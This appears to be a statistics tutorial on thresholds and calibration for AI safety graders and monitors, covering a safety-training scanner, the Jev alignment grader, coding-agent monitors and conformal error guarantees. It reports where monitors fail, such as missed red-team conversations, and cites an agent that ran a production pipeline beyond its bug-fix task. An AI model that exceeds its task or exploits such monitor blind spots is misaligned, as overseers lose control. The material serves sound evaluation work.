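A study of a blood marker for liver cancer shows that a steady AUROC gives little information about the threshold. In *PIVKA-II and hematological parameters in hepatocellular carcinoma and non-malignant chronic liver disease*, Hashmi and Ilyas (2026) measured the marker PIVKA-II in 74 patients with liver cancer and 86 with other chronic liver disease. They chose 82.1 units as the cut-off because it had the highest Youden's index, and checked it with 1,000 bootstrap resamples and with ten-fold cross-validation repeated 50 times.

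| | In-sample | Cross-validated |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.753 | 0.751 |
| Sensitivity | 86.4% | 80.0% |
| Specificity | 56.0% | 55.2% |
| Youden's index | 0.424 | 0.352 |

The bootstrap estimate of optimism in AUROC was less than 0.001, as expected for a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. Youden's index, which does depend on it, fell by 0.07 on held-out patients. Nearly all of that drop came from sensitivity, which fell by six percentage points, so the test would miss about 20% of cancers instead of 14%. Hashmi and Ilyas still describe the cross-validated figures as consistent with the originals.

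The cut-off itself was far less certain. Across the resamples, the median chosen cut-off was 142 units, and the middle 95% ranged from 59 to 716. A cut-off of 59 would flag about half the patients without cancer, whose median concentration was 59.6. A cut-off of 716 would miss more than half of the cancers, because the median concentration among cancer patients was 462.

The range can be this wide because very different cut-offs have similar values of Youden's index. The median resample had a sensitivity of 79.7% and a specificity of 61.6%, giving an index of 0.413, almost the same as the 0.424 at the original cut-off. When the curve is this flat near its maximum, a few patients determine where the maximum falls. Moving the cut-off within this flat region barely changes the index but does change how many cancers the test misses.

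A higher AUROC doesn't mean a steadier cut-off either. Platelet count separated the two groups less well, with an AUROC of 0.642, but its cut-offs stayed between 110 and 150.

In the same study, the AUROC in single test folds of about 16 patients had a standard deviation of 0.124 and ranged from 0.480 to 0.953. A standard error calculated by dividing 0.124 by the square root of the 500 folds would give an interval of about 0.74 to 0.76, which is too narrow. The bootstrap interval that Hashmi and Ilyas report is 0.670 to 0.827, seven times as wide. The raw range of the folds is too wide, because it reflects how noisy a test on 16 patients is.

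### A scanner tested on 14 models

Some safety graders judge whole models instead of single responses, so each labelled item is a model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for missing or altered safety training. It gives a model 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts, one harmful and one harmless in each pair, and records the model's internal activations. The score is the distance between the two groups of activations, in standard deviations. A low score is a bad sign because it means the model hardly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

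A score above 3.5 counts as "pass", a score below 2.0 as "critical" and anything between as "warning". Messenger set these thresholds on the same 14 models that he used to test the scanner. Seven were ordinary models with safety training, which he labelled "pass". The other seven were altered models or base models without safety training, and he labelled two of these "warning" and five "critical".

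With thresholds recalculated by leave-one-out cross-validation, the scanner got 10 of 14 right, or 71%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 45% to 88%. Calling every model safe would get 7 of 14 right, or 50%, which is inside that interval.

A direct comparison is hardly more conclusive. The scanner does better than the rule of calling everything safe on four models and worse on one. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 3 times in 8.

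The "pass" threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, depending on which model was left out. Two altered models score 3.33 and 4.54, so both would pass at the lowest threshold and neither would pass at the highest. Mistral-7B-Instruct alone may account for the whole range. Its published score of 1.39 is the lowest of any model labelled "pass", and without it the lowest is 4.55. If the threshold is set halfway between the lowest "pass" score and the highest "warning" score, 4.54, it comes to 2.97 with Mistral and 4.55 without it, which matches both ends of the range.

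Messenger argues that the four errors are informative, not just noise, and that two of them were due to wrong labels. The scanner called Mistral critical when its label was "pass", and Mistral complied with 95% of 20 harmful test prompts. The scanner also called an altered Llama model critical when its label was "warning", and that model complied with 93%. He accepts the other two errors as real misses, since the scanner passed two altered models that complied with nearly everything.

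If a model's behaviour can overrule its label when the scanner disagrees with that label, it should also be able to when the two agree. Two Llama models were labelled "pass" and also passed by the scanner, yet they complied with 57% of the harmful prompts. The table changes the standard for the labels and leaves the scanner's verdicts as they were. Every row except the first counts both "warning" and "critical" as unsafe.

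| What counts as unsafe | Scanner correct, of 14 | Best result from one verdict for all |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger's three labels | 10 | 7 (all safe) |
| Altered, or without safety training | 11 | 7 (either) |
| Complies with more than 60% of prompts | 12 | 8 (all unsafe) |
| Complies with more than 50% of prompts | 10 | 10 (all unsafe) |

Messenger's argument is half right. The Llama error was only about severity, and it disappears when the question is whether a model is safe. The Mistral label is wrong only if the scanner is meant to predict behaviour. If the scanner is meant to detect altered training, as the paper's title suggests, flagging Mistral is a false alarm.

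Judging every model by behaviour can raise the score to 12 of 14 or leave it at 10, depending on the cutoff for compliance rate. A cutoff of 60% is defensible because no model's rate fell between 57% and 75%, but anyone choosing it now has already seen the results. Twenty prompts are also too few to show whether a model with a 57% rate belongs above or below the cutoff, since the interval for that rate is roughly 36% to 76%. The compliance rates also come from a crude grader, which searches for refusal phrases near the start of each response.

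The scores are also uncertain. Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs 1,000 times for each model and each of three safety concepts. The median 95% interval was 3.4 standard deviations wide, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the "pass" threshold of 3.5. One model scored 8.37, above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The scanner searches for the direction and layer that best separate the prompts, so its scores are optimistic for the same reason that a threshold performs better on the items used to choose it. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead, which would put four of the seven ordinary models below 3.5.

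Even 14 overstates the number of independent items, because nine of the models belong to the Llama family. When the test leaves out one Llama model, the other eight still help set the thresholds. Leaving out a whole family at a time would better test how the scanner handles an unfamiliar one, but there are only four families, and two of those contain a single model each.

Messenger calls the 71% exploratory, advises against using the scanner as the only safety check, and suggests a larger set of at least 30 models. If the scanner got 21 of 30 right, the interval would run from 52% to 83%.

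## Whether the grader's probabilities can be trusted

A threshold can perform well in cross-validation even if the grader's scores are wrong as probabilities. Suppose a grader gives 200 labelled items only four different scores, and each score equals the share of failures among the items that received it.

| Score | Items | Failures | Failure rate | Score after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.05 |
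| 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.40 |

F1 is highest, at 0.68, when the grader flags the 60 items in the last two rows, which it does at any threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.6. Halving every score keeps the items in the same order, so any threshold above 0.15 and up to 0.3 now gives the same verdicts. An evaluator who fits the threshold on labels will choose one in the new range and get the same F1. AUROC doesn't change either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this for any strictly increasing change to the scores.

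The halved scores mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities. The sum of the scores should estimate the number of failures, but the halved scores add up to 32 when there are 64. They also lead to the wrong decisions when an evaluator sets the threshold by weighing misses against false alarms. If a miss is as bad as four false alarms, the evaluator should flag any item with at least a 1 in 5 chance of being a failure, so the threshold for calibrated scores is 0.2. Applied to the halved scores, that threshold leaves the 40 items scored 0.15 unflagged, and 12 of those are failures.

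### Measuring calibration

A grader is calibrated if, among the items it scores p, a fraction p are failures. A reliability curve shows whether this holds by plotting the failure rate in each bin of scores against the bin's average score. A calibrated grader's curve follows the diagonal. The halved grader's curve rises twice as steeply, because items it scores 0.40 fail 80% of the time.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

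ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |failure rate in bin − mean score in bin|

For the halved grader, this is (100 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.15 + 30 × 0.30 + 30 × 0.40) / 200 = 0.16. It equals the difference between the base rate (0.32) and the mean score (0.16) because the scores are too low in every bin. Afrin and Shihab prove that the true calibration error is always at least this difference, so comparing the mean score with the base rate is a quick first check.

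A low ECE doesn't make a grader useful. One that gives every item a score of 0.32 has an ECE of zero on this set and can't tell failures from negatives. The Brier score catches this. It is the average squared difference between the score and the label, counting a failure as 1 and a negative as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

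Reliability is the average squared distance from the diagonal, so a high value means poor calibration. Resolution measures how much the failure rates in the bins differ from the base rate, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

| Grader | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| Halved scores | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.190 |
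| 0.32 for every item | 0 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.218 |

Some researchers calculate ECE by comparing the grader's confidence in its verdicts with the share of correct verdicts instead of the failure rate. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for nine models that screen prompts or responses for harmful content, in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Even the best average ECEs were poor, at 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, and the team concluded that such models tend to be overconfident.

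One of their results shows underconfidence instead. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of its verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the ECE. The rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied, and F1 doesn't measure that mismatch.

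General-purpose models have a similar problem. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 of them to pick the correct answer from each of 350 pairs. GPT-4o was right about half the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 39% using its stated confidence, 47% using its vote share over ten runs and 45% using token probabilities. These models are now dated, but none of the three ways of measuring confidence solved the problem.

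### Why a perfect grader has an ECE above zero

On a small labelled set, even a perfectly calibrated grader will usually have an ECE above zero. In the first table, the 30 items scored 0.6 contained exactly 18 failures. In another sample from the same source, 30 such items could easily contain 15 or 21, because the standard deviation of the number of failures is 2.7. Either number puts the bin 0.1 away from the diagonal. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so a bin that is too high doesn't cancel one that is too low.

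If the true failure rates are those in the table, the calibrated grader's expected ECE is about 0.04 on 200 items and about 0.09 on 50. It drops below 0.01 only with several thousand items. Using more bins raises the expected ECE because each bin has fewer items, but using very few can hide real errors that cancel within a bin.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains the bias in the same way and finds that it is largest for well-calibrated models. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes subtracting an estimate of the bias, and notes that the bias may differ between models, which makes it risky to rank two graders by raw ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits the reliability curve on one set of items and measures the error on another. A badly fitted curve can only lower its measure, so noise no longer looks like miscalibration.

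An evaluator can also simulate a calibrated grader with the same scores. For each labelled item, they draw a new label that is a failure with probability equal to the item's score. They then compute the ECE on the new labels and repeat the process 1,000 times. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is unlikely to explain it.

### Repairing the probabilities

Recalibration replaces each score with a corrected one. The common methods differ mainly in how many numbers they estimate from the labels. Several work on the log-odds of a score, log(p / (1 − p)), which can be any real number.

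- An intercept shift adds the same amount to every item's log-odds. It has one parameter and suits a grader whose scores are all too low or all too high.
- Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it has two parameters and can also stretch or compress the scores.
- Isotonic regression fits any set of steps that never goes down as the score rises. It can have as many levels as there are distinct scores.

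The next table applies all three to the halved scores, fitting each on the 200 labelled items.

| Halved score | Failure rate | Intercept shift | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Isotonic regression always brings the ECE to zero on the items used to fit it, however bad the grader is, because it copies the failure rates in those items, even when they are due to chance. Every recalibration method therefore needs its own cross-validation, with the Brier score and ECE calculated from the pooled held-out scores.

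*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that Platt scaling was the most robust default for calibrating the combined scores of several language-model judges. Isotonic regression overfitted when these scores took few distinct values, as grader scores often do. According to *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), isotonic regression can correct errors that Platt's S-shaped curve can't, but has more variance. Isotonic regression therefore makes more sense with 2,000 labels than with 100.

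With very few labels, even two parameters may be too many. Afrin and Shihab tested recalibration on eight small models that scored whether answers were correct, in eight domains such as mathematics and summarisation. With 16 labels from the same domain, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score on other items by an average of 0.136. Temperature scaling, which only multiplies the log-odds and so has one parameter, lowered it by an average of 0.171. The confidence intervals overlap a lot, so this is weak evidence that one parameter is better. The source of the labels mattered more. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 12% of cases when they fitted it on labels from the same domain, and in 34% when the labels came from a different one.

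Temperature scaling did well partly because the original scores were very poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.393, so pulling them towards 0.5 helped. It can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't correct the halved grader, whose highest score has to rise from 0.40 to 0.80.

Better probabilities can also produce worse verdicts if the threshold is unchanged. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a system accepted answers that scored at least 0.5 and abstained on the rest, with a fixed penalty for each abstention. Applying Platt scaling fitted on the other domains reduced the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty per decision from 0.507 to 0.728. An evaluator who recalibrates should therefore choose the threshold again, within the same training folds. Someone who needs only verdicts can skip recalibration, since a strictly increasing correction doesn't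 change the verdicts when the threshold is fitted on labels.

### A grader that is calibrated only on average

The most detailed evidence on an alignment grader's probabilities comes from Guo and colleagues' tests of Jev. Jev is a favourable case because its developer trained it by reinforcement learning specifically to return calibrated probabilities.

Their collection, RLCDAlignBench, covers 44 benchmarks and ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and reward hacking. The 7,193 items come from five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Fixed rules label the items in 20 benchmarks, and language-model graders label those in the other 24. The team considers the labels of only 11 benchmarks validated, either by a known correct answer or by a human-checked scorer. Its own audit found problems with the labels of eight others.

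The team left six benchmarks out of its summary figures because they had fewer than five failures or fewer than five negatives. The calibration results come from the 31 of the remaining 38 benchmarks that allow the generic question in yes/no form.

The median ECE within a benchmark was 0.168, whereas simulations of the kind described above gave 0.074 for a perfectly calibrated grader. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the ECE was above the 95th percentile of the simulated values. Pooling all the items hides this miscalibration and gives an ECE of 0.047, which would look excellent on its own.

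Pooling benchmarks hides errors that go in opposite directions. If items scored 0.3 fail 10% of the time on one benchmark and 50% on another of the same size, they fail 30% overall. The pooled curve is then right at 0.3, although the score is off by 0.2 on both benchmarks.

Jev's errors are mostly due to scores that don't reflect how common failures are in a given file, although it usually ranks the items in that file well. In an appendix that groups the items into 48 files, its average score over all files was 0.344, close to the overall failure rate of 0.362. Within a file, the median AUROC was 0.905, but the median difference between the average score and the failure rate was 0.125.

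This isn't surprising, because Jev scores one item at a time, without information about how many of the others are failures. A one-phrase description of the failure also can't specify exactly what each benchmark counts as one. On jailbreaks, the ECE was only 0.040. On social bias it was 0.546, and the average score was 0.351 although the failure rate was 90%. The social bias labels depend on whether two outputs written for different demographic groups differ in a stereotyped way, and Guo and colleagues say that the generic question is about something else.

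They attribute about half of the typical ECE to the small number of items per benchmark, apparently because the simulated ECE is about half the real one. That share is probably too high. Noise adds a lot to the ECE of a calibrated grader but very little when the real error is large. If a bin's true distance from the diagonal is twice the standard deviation of the noise, noise increases the expected distance by only about 1%. A measure corrected for the bias from noise gave a median of 0.182, although it averages squared errors and so isn't directly comparable with 0.168.

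The answer format also affected the errors. When the team asked the generic question as yes or no, Jev's scores were too close to the middle, and in a typical file only 9% of them were at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. When the team offered "yes", "no" and "undetermined" as options, the scores were too extreme. An evaluator who changes the answer format should therefore check the calibration again, even if the wording of the question stays the same.

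Guo and colleagues also tried to correct the base rate without labels. Their method estimates the base rate from the scores, adjusts the scores to match, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. It lowered the median F1 from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690, depending on the starting estimate. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the same kind of correction was the only one that made the Brier score worse on average.

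No method can guarantee calibration on a new source from unlabelled scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by considering two sources in which every item looks the same to the grader, but 25% of the items are failures in one source and 75% in the other. The unlabelled data are identical, so any method must return the same probability for both sources, and that probability is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them.

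A reviewer with limited time could still use the scores to decide which verdicts to check, starting with those near 0.5. When the team kept only the half of Jev's verdicts with scores furthest from 0.5, the median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. But this depends on the grader being able to recognise the failure in question. On social bias, the tenth of verdicts with scores furthest from 0.5 were all wrong.

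### What fitting the threshold gained

The next table gives Jev's median F1 on the 31 benchmarks for each way of setting the threshold. The last column counts the benchmarks where flagging every item would have done at least as well.

| Threshold | Median F1 | No better than flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 8 of 31 |
| Fitted on 10 labels | 0.793 | 4 of 31 |
| Fitted on 20 labels | 0.797 | 4 of 31 |
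| Fitted on 50 labels | 0.803 | 2 of 26 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.822 | 4 of 31 |
| Best possible on the same items | 0.849 | not reported |

The 50-label row leaves out five benchmarks with fewer than 60 items. The last row is an in-sample result, so part of its lead over cross-validation comes from optimistic bias.

The best threshold was usually below 0.5, with a median of 0.35. That alone doesn't show that Jev's scores are too low. Even for a calibrated grader, the best threshold is half the best F1, so it would be about 0.42 here.

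Most of the gain from fitting came from a few benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Benchmarks | F1 at 0.5 | F1 with 10 labels | F1 cross-validated | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 8 | 0.721 | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| Language-model grader, not validated | 16 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.595 |
| Fixed rule, not validated | 4 | 0.535 | 0.829 | 0.906 | 0.597 |
| Problem found in audit | 3 | 0.640 | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.826 |

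Cross-validating the threshold helped most clearly on a test of whether a model can be tricked into granting access it should refuse. Jev ranked the 300 responses well (AUROC 0.953) but scored nearly all of them below 0.5. Its F1 was 0.095 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.928 with a cross-validated one.

On the eight validated benchmarks, the median F1 fell with cross-validation, but the median change per benchmark was +0.008. The two figures can differ in direction because the benchmark in the middle of the ranking isn't the same before and after fitting. The interval around the change was −0.043 to +0.044, so fitting appears to have made no measurable difference on average. It did help on StrongREJECT, the only validated jailbreak benchmark, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.921. On the other two jailbreak benchmarks in the summary, F1 rose by 0.026 and 0.050.

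The cross-validated threshold gave a lower F1 than a threshold of 0.5 on six of the 31 benchmarks, by 0.013 to 0.156. The largest loss was on a privacy benchmark with 18 failures, which leaves about nine for choosing each threshold. Small numbers don't explain every loss, since F1 also fell by 0.044 on a benchmark with 102 failures and 196 negatives.

On four more benchmarks, the fitted threshold did no better than flagging everything, and on two of them its F1 was exactly the same. Failures made up 70% to 94% of the items on these four, so flagging everything gave an F1 of at least 0.82.

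These four still count as large improvements over 0.5. On one sycophancy benchmark, Jev ranked the items barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.540. Fitting the threshold still raised its F1 from 0.640 to 0.901, the same score as flagging all 150 items. A monitor that sends every response for review would be worthless. The rise in median F1 therefore overstates how much the verdicts improved. Also reporting specificity, or the F1 of flagging everything, would expose such cases.

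### Whether ten labels are enough

Guo and colleagues recommend using the generic question with a threshold fitted on ten labelled items. Ten labels captured three quarters of the gain from cross-validation, which used about 80 labels for each threshold on a typical benchmark. Going from ten to 50 added very little. But the advice depends on conditions that many evaluators won't meet.

The benchmarks had a high base rate of failures. The published F1 for flagging every item implies that failures made up about 40% of a typical benchmark, so ten random items would include about four. At a base rate of 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten items include no failures, and at 2% the chance is 82%. If the sample has no failures, every threshold has an F1 of zero or no defined F1, so the labels can't help an evaluator choose between thresholds. At a base rate of 2%, an evaluator would need about 200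 random labels to expect four failures.

The reported figures also summarise 200 random draws of ten items per benchmark, while an evaluator gets only one draw. After fitting on all ten labels, the evaluator has none left to check whether that draw was a lucky one. Where the labels were most trustworthy, fitting on ten of them made the verdicts slightly worse.

Ten labels are better suited to detecting a badly wrong threshold than to fine-tuning one. If several labelled failures score 0.2 and the negatives score 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 is clearly too high. But classifying one more of the ten items correctly at 0.45 than at 0.5 is not enough reason to lower the threshold.

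### Severity scores for coding agents

Many safety graders return severity ratings instead of probabilities. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 language models that rated transcripts of AI coding agents from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). "Calibration" here means agreement with a reference rating, since a rating of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of failure.

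The team took real coding sessions and had a language model insert a failure into each, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. This produced 2,904 transcripts. The reference ratings came from a separate, more elaborate process in which several models were told what had been inserted. The team refined this process until its ratings matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 cases.

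Spearman correlation measures how closely the order of a model's ratings matches the reference, which is enough for finding the 50 worst transcripts. Mean absolute error measures how many points the ratings are off on average, which matters if every transcript above a fixed rating triggers a review. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest correlation of any single model, at 0.90. The lowest error for a single model was about 0.9 points.

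Claude models often identified a violation but gave it a low rating, especially in internal development work, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reduced their ratings least. In one of the two transcripts the report describes in detail, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline (reference rating 8). In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design (reference rating 2). The last column lists the whole-number thresholds that would flag the first transcript and pass the second.

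| Grader | Production pipeline | Public token | Thresholds that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 | 2 to 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | none |

A threshold of 7 would suit GPT-5.4 but make Opus 4.8 miss the production run. Opus 4.8 separates the two transcripts just as well with a threshold of 4 or 5. An evaluator who replaces the grader model therefore has to refit the threshold, even with the same rubric. If a model gives both transcripts the same rating, no threshold can separate them. Two transcripts are too few to tell which model is better overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does well here, is among the models that Apollo Research advises against using alone.

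Averaging several ratings from one model reduces random variation but not the model's tendency to rate too high or too low. Averaging ratings from different models worked better because some of their biases cancelled out, especially between models from different companies. The best combination of three models had an average error of 0.82 points. The team chose that combination on the same transcripts it used to measure the error, and describes the result as an upper bound on the benefit.

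The reference ratings also came from language models, so any bias those models share with the graders would go unnoticed. The Claude Opus and Sonnet models often agreed with one another at least as closely as the best grader agreed with the reference, and the ratings from Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.93. Agreement that close may reflect shared bias as much as accuracy. Human ratings of a random sample of the transcripts would help distinguish shared bias from accuracy, and an evaluator would need human labels anyway to turn the ratings into probabilities of failure.

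## Thresholds that come with an error guarantee

Cross-validation estimates the error rate of a chosen threshold. Some evaluators instead start with an error rate they can accept, such as false positives on at most 5% of negatives, and want a threshold that will stay within it on new items. A threshold that only just meets the limit on the labelled set will exceed it on new items about half the time, so the rules described here add a safety margin large enough to prove a bound on the error rate.

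The proofs assume that labelled and new items are exchangeable, as random draws from one source are, but the scores need not be calibrated or follow any particular distribution.

### Limiting false positives

Suppose an evaluator has n labelled negatives and wants to flag no more than a share a of new ones. The rule is to sort the negatives by score and flag only items that score above the k-th smallest, where

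k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Statisticians call the k-th smallest value an order statistic.

This works because a new negative is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the n labelled ones, provided all n + 1 are exchangeable and no scores tie. The rule flags it only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, which happens with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). The choice of k keeps that probability at or below a, and ties can only lower it.

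With 180 negatives and a limit of 5%, k is 172, so eight labelled negatives score above the threshold. On average, at most 9/181 (4.97%) of new negatives will score above it. The guarantee therefore allows one fewer false positive than the nine that would meet the limit on the labelled set alone.

The rule requires k to be no larger than n, which takes at least 19 negatives for a limit of 5% and 99 for a limit of 1%. A specificity of 0.995, as in the antibody tests mentioned earlier, requires 199. With fewer negatives, the only choice that provably meets the limit is to flag nothing.

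Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, write the same rule as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of labelled negatives scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

The grader flags an item if p is at most a. An item that outscores all 99 labelled negatives has a p of 0.01. This means that a new negative would rank this high at most 1% of the time, not that the item has a 1% chance of being a negative. The same set of negatives can support several values of a at once. One email-screening system calls in an analyst when p is at most 0.10, calls in a specialist at 0.01, and blocks the email at 0.005.

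The guarantee is an average over all the labelled sets an evaluator might have drawn, so it does not limit the false-positive rate of a threshold chosen from any one set. With 19 negatives and a limit of 5%, the threshold goes just above the highest-scoring negative. The true false-positive rate then exceeds 5% in 38% of labelled sets (0.95¹⁹) and exceeds 10% in 14% of them. Other sets give rates well below 5%, which keeps the average within the limit.

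### Limiting misses

The same argument works for failures. If the threshold is the lowest score among n known failures, the grader misses a new failure only if that failure scores below all of them. On average, that happens at most 1/(n + 1) of the time.

An evaluator can also bound the miss rate with a stated confidence. The true miss rate can exceed 5% only if all n labelled failures came from the top-scoring 95% of failures, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. With 59 failures, that probability is just under 5%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%. To be equally confident that it is at most 1%, the evaluator needs 299 failures.

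| Known failures | Average miss rate, at most | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

These limits already account for the evaluator's use of the same failures to choose the threshold. They are one-sided, unlike the earlier intervals for sensitivity.

Using the lowest score makes the threshold depend on one item. If someone mislabels a harmless response as a failure and it scores 0.02, the threshold drops to 0.02 and the grader flags nearly everything. An evaluator with more labels can use the second-lowest score instead, which requires 93 labelled failures to give the same 95% confidence that the grader misses at most 5% of failures, or the third-lowest, which requires 124.

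Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use the lowest-score rule without this calculation. They trained three classifiers to detect harmful text, then scored 100 harmful and 100 harmless items from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated toxic and benign statements. They compared the threshold that maximised Youden's index with a "pessimistic threshold", the lowest score among the 100 harmful items. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall.

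| Classifier | Youden threshold | Misses, of 100 | False positives, of 100 | Pessimistic threshold | Misses, of 100 | False positives, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 14 | 6 | 0.13 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 15 | 25 | 0.15 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0 | 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 3 |

Kezins and colleagues describe the pessimistic threshold as a "zero-miss safety guarantee on the observed dataset". This guarantee is true by construction and doesn't extend to other items. For new items, the order-statistic argument shows that if the 100 harmful items are exchangeable with future ones, each classifier will miss at most 1% of harmful items on average, and at most 3% with 95% confidence.

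The false positives at the pessimistic threshold are a fair held-out result, because the harmless items were not used to choose it. GPT-2, a weak classifier, has to flag 83% of harmless items to get the same bound that Llama gets while flagging 3%.

In a larger set of 10,000, the team also found known harmful items that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below all of these thresholds. These scores are consistent with the bound, which limits how many failures score below the threshold but not how far below they score. A miss rate of 1% would mean about 100 misses in a set that size.

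### Conformal risk control

Some misses matter more than others. Conformal risk control extends the order-statistic rule from counts of errors to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only rise, or only fall, as the threshold goes up. For misses, it works like this:

1. Fix the grader and choose a limit ε on the average loss.
2. At each threshold, add up the losses on the n labelled failures.
3. Add 1 to the total, as if the next failure were the worst possible case, and divide by n + 1.
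4. Choose the highest threshold at which the result is at most ε.

If every miss has a loss of 1, the method is the same as the order-statistic rule. Suppose missing a severe failure has a loss of 1 and missing a mild one has a loss of 0.2. With 49 labelled failures and a limit of 0.05, the total loss can be at most 1.5, so the threshold may miss one severe failure and two mild ones, but not two severe ones. The method can't limit F1 or precision because either can go up or down as the threshold rises.

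*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to conversations still in progress. The monitor checks every step and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. Each conversation counts as one item, scored by its most suspicious step, so the guarantee limits the share of safe conversations that ever set off an alarm. A false-positive limit that applied to each step separately would let false alarms accumulate in long conversations.

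The false-positive rate stayed within the limit on both of their datasets of harmful interactions. But on one of them, a set of conversations with red-teamers, the monitor caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations however high they set the limit. There, the monitor used scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. On the other dataset, the classifier had trained on similar examples, and the monitor caught nearly everything. A poor grader can meet a false-positive limit as reliably as a good one, but it will miss more failures.

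### Learn-then-Test

Conformal risk control limits the average over labelled sets. Learn-then-Test gives a bound that holds with a stated confidence for the labelled set the evaluator actually has:

1. Before looking at the labelled set, list the candidate thresholds, the limit on misses and the acceptable chance δ that the guarantee is wrong.
2. For each candidate, calculate how likely it would be to see so few misses if its true miss rate were exactly at the limit.
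3. Certify the candidates for which this probability is at most δ divided by the number of candidates.
4. Among the certified candidates, use the one with the fewest false positives.

The division in step 3 is the Bonferroni correction, which is needed because each extra candidate is another chance to pass by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold meets the limit, so the evaluator can choose any of them.

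This example uses an invented set of 100 failures and 200 negatives, with a limit of 10% on misses and a δ of 5%. The third column is calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Threshold | Misses, of 100 | Chance of so few misses at a true rate of 10% | False positives, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.0003 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.008 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.024 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.45 | 12 |

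With four candidate thresholds, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Only 0.2 and 0.3 meet this, so the evaluator uses 0.3 and accepts 44 false positives. Conformal risk control would choose 0.5, because (9 + 1)/101 is 9.9%, and would have 12 false positives. Getting a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence instead of on average therefore adds 32 false positives. An evaluator who always allowed nine misses in 100 would have a true miss rate above 10% in about 45% of labelled sets.

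Because thresholds have a natural order, they can be tested in sequence without dividing δ among them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests candidates from the safest to the riskiest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first that fails. In this example, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 pass at 0.05 and 0.5 fails, so the evaluator can use 0.4, which gives 30 false positives. The order must be fixed before anyone sees the results.

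### What the proofs require of the grader and the labels

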